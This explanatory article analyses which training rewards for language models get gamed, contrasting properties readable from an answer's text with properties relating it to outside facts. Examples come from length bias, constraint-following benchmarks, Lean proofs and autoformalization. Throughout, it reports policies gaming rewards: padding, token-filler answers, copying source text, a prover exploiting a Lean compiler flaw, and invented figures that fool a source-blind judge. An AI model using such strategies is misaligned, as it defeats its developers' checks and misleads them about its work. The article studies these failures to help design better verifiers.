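# Surface-defined and relational properties as a predictor of which rewards can be gamed

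## What are surface-defined and relational properties, and when is a reward gamed?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. A verifier gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

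Each reward scores some property of an answer. Surface-defined properties can be determined from the answer's text alone, such as its length or whether it is valid JSON, a standard data format. Relational properties hold between the answer and something outside it, such as whether the answer is correct or agrees with a document it cites. A reward is gamed when training raises it without producing the improvement the developer wanted. The distinction between surface-defined and relational properties is one possible way to predict which rewards are prone to gaming.

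### How a verifier's reward trains a policy

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to a stored correct one, called the reference. An execution-based checker runs a program on test inputs, or passes a mathematical proof to proof-checking software such as Lean. A model-based verifier is a second language model that judges the answer against the reference. Other rewards use no reference. For example, a language model may grade an answer by a rubric, a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

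One training run can reward both kinds of property. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right, which is a relational property. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning stood between designated tags, which is a surface-defined property because anyone can see it from the text. For the successor model, R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had sometimes mixed Chinese and English. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the team kept it for readability.

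Both models learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. From the group's mean reward $m$ and its standard deviation $s$, the algorithm computes an advantage $A_i$ for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose one of the four answers in a group earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

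The formula doesn't take into account why an answer was rewarded, so a reward of 1 given by mistake pushes the model towards that answer exactly as strongly as a deserved one. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

### Intrinsic and relational properties

Philosophers have long distinguished intrinsic properties, which a thing has purely because of how it is, from extrinsic properties, which it has because of how it relates to other things. Mass is a standard example of an intrinsic property, and being an uncle is a standard example of an extrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a test from David Lewis, by which perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ.

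A counterfeit banknote illustrates the test. In *The impossibility of perfect forgeries?* (2015), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Roy Cook imagines an artist who makes a piece of paper physically identical to a dollar bill. It is still not a dollar bill, because of where it came from. The artist knows this as long as he remembers making it, but once he has shuffled it into a pile of genuine notes and lost track of it, he can't identify it by examining the notes.

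Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* uses sunburn in the same way. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun caused it in only one of them, only that person is sunburned. An expert who can inspect the skin but not ask about its history can't tell them apart. The expert can identify only what Davidson calls "sunnishburn", a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. A verifier that has only the text of an answer is in the same position. When the developer wants it to reward correctness, it may instead reward features of the text that an incorrect answer can also have.

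Let $y$ be the answer. A surface-defined property is a function $P(y)$ of the answer alone, while a relational property is a function $R(y, z)$ that also depends on the relatum $z$, the thing at the other end of the relation. Two identical answers must have the same value of $P$, but their values of $R$ can differ if $z$ differs. The fixed rules for what counts as a word, or as valid JSON, are part of the definition of $P$ because they are the same for every answer.

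The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "relational" is not strictly the opposite of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms is a relation, but it holds between parts of the same body. Similarly, if the last paragraph of an answer repeats the first, both paragraphs are in $y$, so repetition counts as surface-defined.

A relatum is accessible if the verifier can consult it when assigning the reward, and inaccessible otherwise. The prompt is nearly always accessible, so a verifier can at least compare the answer with the question. For an answer checker, $z$ is the stored reference.

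### One medical answer, six properties

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics shorten a common cold and attaches a leaflet from a clinic. The policy replies in three bullet points: antibiotics do not shorten a cold; the policy is 95% confident of this; the leaflet recommends rest and fluids instead. A developer might want to reward any of the following.

| Property of the answer | Kind | Relatum |
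|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | surface-defined | none |
| Bulleted | surface-defined | none |
| Correct | relational | the medical facts about antibiotics and colds |
| Calibrated | relational | the truth of this and many other claims made with the same confidence |
| Faithful to the source | relational | the leaflet |
| Honest | relational | what the model itself believes |

An answer can have one of the four relational properties and lack another, because each property relates it to something different. If the leaflet is out of date, an answer can be faithful to it and wrong. If the model has picked up a false belief, an answer can be honest and wrong, or dishonest and right. Calibration, unlike the other three, hardly applies to a single answer, because it requires that about 95% of the claims the policy makes at 95% confidence turn out true.

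Whether a relatum is accessible depends on the training set-up as much as on the property. The medical facts are accessible, in effect, if a doctor has settled the question and the developer has stored the result as a reference. No such reference exists for a question that medicine has not settled. The leaflet is accessible if the developer passes it to the verifier along with the answer, which is easy to do. The model's beliefs are harder to make accessible because there is no document to pass on.

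### Three ways to raise a reward without the improvement

If the developer trains on one of these properties and the average reward rises, the policy may have improved as intended, but there are three other possibilities.

A *verifier error* occurs when the verifier gives the reward although the property is absent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, some language models acting as judges approved an answer that was only a colon. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which verifiers gave credit for criteria that asked for two things when the answer supplied only one.

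In *trivial satisfaction*, the property is present, but the policy has obtained it in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a summary that copies the leaflet word for word is faithful but useless as a summary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a case from actual training. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only that the response gave each example the right label. Trained models often listed the correct labels one by one without inferring a rule.

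In a *proxy gap*, the output has the rewarded property, but that property was only a stand-in for what the developer wanted. For example, length can stand in for thoroughness, and then a padded answer earns the reward. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reproduces an example from a dataset of such tricks. The prompt asks for a haiku, to be scored on syllable structure and the number of nature-related words. The first line of the reply is the word "tree" five times, which meets the syllable requirement for that line.

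Verifier error differs from the other two because a perfect verifier would eliminate it, while the copied summary and the haiku would still score just as well. The border between trivial satisfaction and a proxy gap is less sharp. Faithfulness could be seen as a proxy for a useful and faithful summary, which would make the copied leaflet a proxy gap too. The distinction is still useful because the developer makes a different mistake in each case. With the leaflet, the developer chose a property that a good summary must have but forgot to ask for anything else, whereas padding exploits the choice of a property that a good answer may well lack.

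Terminology varies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "proxy gap" for any difference between the true reward and the reward the verifier gives, which covers all three cases. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that "reward hacking" is ambiguous because it can mean either that training reinforced an unwanted strategy or that a finished model cheated on a task whose scoring it could read in the prompt. Only the first meaning matters for predicting which rewards will be gamed during training.

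### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave that sense its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, one of which is the proxy used in training and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

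$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress by the proxy and is a loss by the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but has lower true value (1 versus 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms show such a reversal. However, they prove that this result rarely carries over. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

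So the definition counts almost every practical reward as hackable, and it can't be used to tell which rewards are worse than others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a workshop version of the paper, concedes that "gameability is far from a guarantee of gaming". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. They instead count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before this stage of training. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Length as a measure of thoroughness fits this description well, because it may track thoroughness before long answers are rewarded and stop doing so afterwards.

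A graded notion, gameability, is more useful than either definition for comparing kinds of property. Gameability is how readily training raises a reward through verifier error, trivial satisfaction or a proxy gap instead of through the intended improvement. Moya and colleagues apply the strict definition of hacking to a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, and split the accepted answers into correct ones and errors. If training raises the share of answers accepted from 50% to 80%, and the share of errors among the accepted from 10% to 50%, correct answers fall from 45% of the total to 40%, and the reward has been hacked. If errors rise only to 30% of the accepted, correct answers rise from 45% to 56%, so these two policies are no evidence of hacking under the strict definition. Yet 19 of the 30 points of extra reward came from accepted errors, and those points count toward gameability.

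The formal definitions also compare only the reward given and the true reward, whereas the three ways of gaming involve a third quantity, whether the scored property is present. Verifier error is a mismatch between the reward and that property, while trivial satisfaction and proxy gaps are mismatches between the property and what the developer wanted. Gupta and Joshi touch on this when they remark that the intended reward is already a choice, and that if it is meant to reflect valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached by flawed steps is an error.

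### The hypothesis

The prediction is that rewards for surface-defined properties will suffer mainly from proxy gaps, rewards for relations with an inaccessible relatum mainly from verifier error, and rewards for relations with an accessible relatum mainly from trivial satisfaction.

A program can count words without mistakes, so a reward for brevity fails only if brevity was not the actual goal. A verifier without access to the relatum, the thing the text is supposed to relate to, has to infer the relation from features of the text that usually accompany it, and the policy can learn to produce those features without the relation. If the verifier has the relatum, the relation is hard to fake, and the easy strategy left to the policy is to satisfy it in a degenerate way, such as by copying.

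This is an inference from experiments designed for other purposes, and later evidence may contradict it. One part already looks fragile. A verifier that has the relatum can still make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an answer checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Gaming is also not guaranteed when the verifier lacks the relatum, because the easiest way to write an answer that looks correct is sometimes to work out the correct answer.

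A rival explanation is that whether a reward can be gamed depends on the type of verifier rather than the kind of property. Guo and colleagues used rules instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found learned models open to hacking in large-scale training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, and a language-model verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6%. However, developers can write a rule only where the property is surface-defined or the reference is available, so the two explanations mostly predict the same failures. Distinguishing them requires experiments that give the same verifier the relatum in some runs and withhold it in others.

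## When does imitating the form amount to having the property?

If a count of an answer's words gives 80, the answer is 80 words long. Unlike the dollar bill in Roy Cook's example, it doesn't need the right origin to qualify. A policy that reproduces the features of the text that $P(y)$ depends on therefore produces the property, whether it learned to be concise or only learned what concise answers look like.

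A verifier for such a property can give a reward by mistake only if it computes $P$ wrongly. For example, a program that counts words by splitting the text at spaces will count a free-standing dash as a word, so a policy that has to reach 80 words could learn to scatter dashes. A programmer can find and fix this bug by looking at texts, without checking any facts about the world. Once the counter is correct, only texts with at least 80 words will pass.

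Soundness does not make 80 words the right thing to reward, however, and the remaining risk lies there.

### Length and format bias in reward models

Developers have mostly encountered this problem with length, often without deciding to reward it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) looked at open datasets of paired answers, which reward models use to learn people's preferences, and found that the longer answer was preferred 56% to 63% of the time. Some of that preference may be deserved, but reward models trained on such data turned a mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

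RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, measures how much a model relies on such cues. A language model rewrites pairs of correct and incorrect answers so that each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each style of the correct answer is then compared with each style of the incorrect one. On "Easy" pairs the correct answer has the richer style, on "Normal" pairs the styles match, and on "Hard" pairs the incorrect answer has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

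*Patterning in Practice* trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, then tried to remove its bias by changing the weight of each training pair. The method estimates how extra weight on a pair would change the model's loss on each RM-Bench split, solves for weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrains the model from scratch. One version targeted the three splits, and another divided them by subject into fifteen targets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

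| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

Before the intervention, the model scored below chance on Hard pairs, so it usually preferred a wrong answer with headings and bullets to a plain correct one. Reweighting with three targets cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard pairs but fell 14.0 points on Easy pairs, and it fell slightly on Normal pairs, where style gives no help. The model relied less on style but had not become better at recognizing correct answers. Scores on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that did not supply the targets, fell slightly in both versions.

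Whether length bias is a verifier error or a proxy gap depends on what the reward is taken to score. If it scores quality, rewarding padding is a verifier error. If it scores whatever the reward model has learned to reward, the padded answer fully has that property, and the problem is a gap between that property and quality. The padded answer really is long under either reading.

The obvious remedy is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried it in a full training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO against a learned reward model, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

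$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

The experiment used penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer predictor of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that the penalty discouraged hedging, since caveats add tokens and reward models tend to score answers without them higher for sounding confident.

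The token counter was accurate in this experiment, and the answers were shorter. But in shortening them, the policy reduced their correctness and calibration, two relational properties that the counter could not measure.

Lamparth and colleagues also argue that the usual tests of such remedies can't detect this. Most tests score the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the harm appears in the answers the policy learns to write afterwards. They prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved elsewhere. Their proof constructs four starting policies for which every such score is identical but training ends differently. When they re-tested one published correction with all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single prompts,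 the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving it.

### Training on instructions that code can check

Length bias arises through a learned reward, so a cleaner test of the simple case uses instructions that ordinary code can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or an exact number of digits. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using IFBench, a benchmark that adds these constraints to ordinary requests and scores only whether the answer meets them.

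Even before any new training, a model can satisfy a constraint without properly answering the request. Given one request on its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which a panel of three language models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which the panel rated 2.00 even though the benchmark gave it full marks.

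Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 95,373 prompts. Each prompt had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Constraint scores on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 on average, while the rated quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five configurations. It fell most for word-level constraints, which the models had found hardest and on which their constraint scores rose most.

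Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model met the constraint only after training. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training, even though its constraint score could not improve there. So the models had become worse at answering in general, in addition to learning to sacrifice content to meet a constraint.

The low quality ratings probably don't just reflect a penalty for short answers. Such a penalty was plausible because the ratings came from a language model that had no reference answer and was instructed to value depth, and the average answer in the smallest configuration shrank from 485 tokens to 152. But long answers scored even lower in a variant of the experiment. The team added a bonus for answers to which the original model assigned high probability given the request alone, and the trained model produced long,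 repetitive text. Its answers averaged 1,677 tokens, and the judge rated them 1.91.

The bonus came from a diagnosis of what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$ and constraints $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is the chance that answer $y$ meets the constraints, which the code checks. The second is how plausible $y$ is as an answer to the request, which the constraint reward doesn't measure. Rewarding the second factor without limit produced the repetition, because repeated phrases are highly predictable. The version that worked, called CALIF, sets a likelihood range instead. The lower end is the likelihood of an answer the untrained model wrote with the constraints, and the upper end is the likelihood of an answer it wrote without them. Answers inside the range earn a small bonus, answers below it earn only the constraint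 reward, and answers above it earn nothing. With CALIF, constraint scores rose to 34.64 and quality held at 4.59. More than half of the original gain in constraint scores disappeared, which suggests that much of it had depended on failing to answer the request.

The hypothesis that rewards for surface-defined properties would suffer from proxy gaps is only partly right here. As expected, verifier error played no visible role, since "No. 0 1 2 3 4," does contain exactly five numbers. But the user had asked for five numbers, so a good answer must contain them. By the test applied to the copied leaflet, this is trivial satisfaction, not a proxy gap. A safer prediction is that rewards for surface-defined properties can be gamed without verifier error. Rubric criteria that check only whether something is present in the answer carry the same risk.

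### Why no cheap imitation of a formal proof passes the checker

Being a formal proof is a surface-defined property, but unlike those discussed so far, it does not look easy to satisfy. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Mathematicians have such proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem.

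With a fixed library and fixed axioms, a formal proof's validity depends only on its text, so validity is surface-defined, as word count is. But a policy cannot earn the reward by writing something that only resembles a proof.

A property can be fixed by the form of a text and still be hard to produce. A word count is easy to hit because each word counts separately, so you can bring any text to 80 words by adding or cutting some, whatever the rest of it says. The lines of a proof depend on one another, since each must follow from earlier ones by a permitted rule and the last must be the theorem. If a policy replaces a hard step with a line that merely sounds right, the checker rejects the proof at that line, and the policy gets no reward for the valid lines around it. In general, the only known way to fill the gap is to find an argument that works.

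Checking a proof can take far less time than finding one. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. The Lean proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 ran to 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the full exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

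A property can be surface-defined without being superficial. A property is superficial if a policy can supply it without doing the work that the developer hoped to reward. Word counts are both surface-defined and superficial, while the validity of a proof of a given hard theorem is only surface-defined. The hypothesis needs this second variable because we can know that the text determines a property without knowing how much work it takes to write a text that has it.

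The type of verifier matters here too, as in the rival explanation. A reader who judges a proof by its fluency and notation can be wrong about whether it is valid, and a policy can easily learn to produce both signs. The reward is protected when the property is hard to produce and the verifier computes the property itself.

This protection depends on the checker's code being correct. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, that must accept every proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that discoveries of bugs in the kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them (Breitner, 2026, in *Riemann con leche*). Developers responded by adding more checkers, reasoning that two independent programs rarely share a bug, and by writing one, con-leche, whose own correctness has a formal proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit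 a Lean bug unless asked to. However, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a 2025 report that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw in version 4.9.0 of Lean's compiler. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if that model found the flaw by chance during training, but training rewards an exploit whether or not it is deliberate.

### What Lean could not check about the Riemann hypothesis

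A valid Lean proof establishes the statement written in the file. Whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis depends on how it relates to the conjecture mathematicians share, and Lean checks only the file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. A user can even redefine the natural numbers first.

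Honest mistakes are the more common danger. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example stating that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed.

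Alpöge's main theorem used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. With $\zeta$ for the Riemann zeta function, it amounts to

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$. The first exclusion is standard, because $\zeta$ is zero at every negative even number and the conjecture concerns only the other zeros. The second looks odd to a mathematician, since $\zeta$ has no value at 1. In Lean every function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there.

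Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells the history of that second exclusion from David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, the mathematicians behind the construction. The formal statement Loeffler first announced did not exclude $s = 1$, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been zero, the point would have been a counterexample, and the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would have been trivially false. The value is not zero, so the original version was equivalent to the corrected one. But it took people who knew the mathematics to notice the issue, and a proof checker would not have detected it.

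The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof as correct the day after its release, separates the human and mechanical parts of the task. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The community then put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A program can compare formal statements because they are text. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without that check, a statement with the right words could have rested on altered definitions.

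People had only about twenty lines left to read, including some further theorems on related functions. Many other results require people to read much more. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions are about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the classification statement is right is that it has a proof, since a garbled version would probably be false.

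In a simpler kind of failure, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. This was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, though OpenAI never said that the code for these results did state it. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

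### Translations that compile but state something else

When a language model writes the formal statement, the difficulty of proof no longer protects the reward from being gamed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gave eight systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean, but not to prove. It counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models from different companies both rated its match to the original meaning at least 9 out of 10. This criterion agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample of 59 cases.

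The strongest system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could try its drafts in Lean and revise them, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Only 57.7% of the statements had a translation that also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed that test and confirmed 54 as real errors, which account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

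One source statement said that a nonempty set of real matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The agent translated this into Lean almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and lacks the identity. The Lean statement is therefore false, though it reads like the original. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows how hard it can be to judge whether a translation has the same meaning as its source, even with both statements available.

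Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of compiling translations by 49.3 points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that were valid code for the wrong statement and failed the test of meaning. The agent was not trained on compilation, but it revised its translations until Lean returned no errors.

Training on compilation alone produces much worse failures. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models for the same translation task, with a reward of 1 for answers that compiled and that a language model judged consistent with the original. Without the consistency check, the model quickly learned to write the same simple, unrelated statement for every problem. Without the compiler check, it learned to copy the original English into its answer, which was consistent with the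 original but was not a formalization. With both checks, accuracy on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, rose from 4.04% to 26.15%.

These runs include both kinds of surface-defined property, with Lean as the checker for each. It is hard to get Lean to accept a proof when the theorem is fixed in advance, but very easy to get it to accept a statement that the policy writes itself, because any well-formed triviality will pass.

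The consistency check is the part that tests the relation, and it is far less reliable than Lean. When Huang and colleagues tested it on deliberately corrupted translations from ProofNet, the weaker of their judge models rejected 79.68% of them. If a system can submit eight wrong translations and needs only one to be accepted, the probability that the judge rejects all eight is $0.7968^8$, or about 16%, assuming its mistakes are independent. Reinforcement learning also makes many attempts at each prompt.

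*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) tried to do without a judge. A second model translated the Lean code back into English, and the reward measured how closely the translation matched the original statement. In some cases the second model repeated the original word for word, which earned full reward no matter how bad the Lean code was.

With better translators, the judge has a different problem, since most of its rejections appear to be mistaken. Zhang and colleagues ran two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on their 227 statements without tools. Over 94% of each model's translations compiled, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83% of the statements. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by two newer models classified only 4 of them as real errors. The review calls for some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed some of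 its own translations, but Lean proofs show that nine pairs of statements the judge had graded differently were equivalent.

The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

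If $f$ and $m$ are both 10%, 79% of the translations a judge rejects are actually wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong. When only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. A judge good enough to train a weak translator would therefore mostly penalize a strong one for faithful translations.

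## Why does checking a relation require access to both of its ends?

The judges of Lean translations made mistakes even though they could read both the translation and the original. A judge that can read only one of the two is limited in a way that improving the judge can't fix.

The summary "The leaflet recommends rest and fluids" is faithful to a leaflet that recommends rest and fluids, and unfaithful to one that recommends a decongestant instead. A judge that sees only the summary has the same input in both cases. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives both summary-leaflet pairs the same score and is wrong about one of them. If it accepts the summary with probability $a$, it errs with probability $1-a$ on the first pair and $a$ on the second. A better judge may choose a different $a$, but the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

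*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A language model that judged this reply without the passages found nothing wrong in three separate runs, since a careful system should decline to guess. When given the passages, the same model flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

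The data-processing inequality, a general version of this argument from information theory, is that processing an input cannot add to the information it carries about something else. A judge does have background knowledge, but that rarely covers what a particular document says. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, on claims with known labels. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound claims, where 50% is chance) was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

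Adding more judges doesn't help if they all depend on the same text. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove that when each judge in a chain receives only what the previous one passed on, later judges can't draw any distinction that the first could not. The proof does not cover a second judge that goes back to the source. *The Verification Tax* (2026) applies similar reasoning to calibration. In the worst case, a judge without the correct answers misestimates another model's calibration error, which lies between 0 and 1, by at least 0.5 on average, however capable the judge is.

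### The lowest possible error rate

Most texts are not as uninformative as the summary of the two leaflets. Let $h(x,y)$ be the probability that the relation holds, given the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. A verifier that accepts the answer is wrong with probability $1-h$, and one that rejects it is wrong with probability $h$. The best it can do is choose the smaller risk each time, so its error rate over all prompts and answers satisfies

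$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{h(x,y),\; 1-h(x,y)\}\big].$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, trace the formula to a 1968 paper by Cover.

If the text reveals whether an answer is faithful, $h$ is close to 0 or 1 and a verifier can do well without the relatum. If the text is uninformative and half the answers are faithful, $h$ is 0.5 and the verifier can do no better than chance. The bound therefore allows for useful judges that lack the relatum. But $h$ depends on the policy that wrote the answers, and training changes that policy. A sentence that is reliable from one policy can be unreliable from another.

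### Why training makes the errors more common

Suppose that half of a policy's summaries contain precise figures, and that these figures are the only useful clue in the text to whether a summary is faithful. Of the summaries with figures, 80% are faithful, compared with 40% of the rest, so 60% are faithful overall. A judge without the documents does best by accepting summaries with figures and rejecting the others, with an error rate of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 30\%$. The judge gives a reward of 1 for figures, and the expected share of faithful summaries among those it rewards is 80%.

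That expectation is correct when training starts. But GRPO then makes summaries with figures more likely, faithful or not. The policy can copy figures from the document or make them up, and making them up works even when the document has none.

A policy that learns to add invented figures to the half of its summaries that lacked them earns the full reward on every summary. At most 60% of its summaries are faithful, because an invented figure can't make an unfaithful summary faithful. If the invented figures are all wrong, the faithful summaries in that half become unfaithful too, and only 40% of the total remain faithful. The average reward doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the judge's error rate rises from 30% to between 40% and 60%.

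The judge has not changed, but $h$ for a summary with figures has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 or less. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that about 80% of the responses given a reward of 0.8 should be correct, and that this should remain true as the policy changes. The second condition is harder to meet. A judge that gives 0.8 to summaries with figures and 0.4 to the others is perfectly calibrated at the start, but it gives the policy the same incentive to invent figures.

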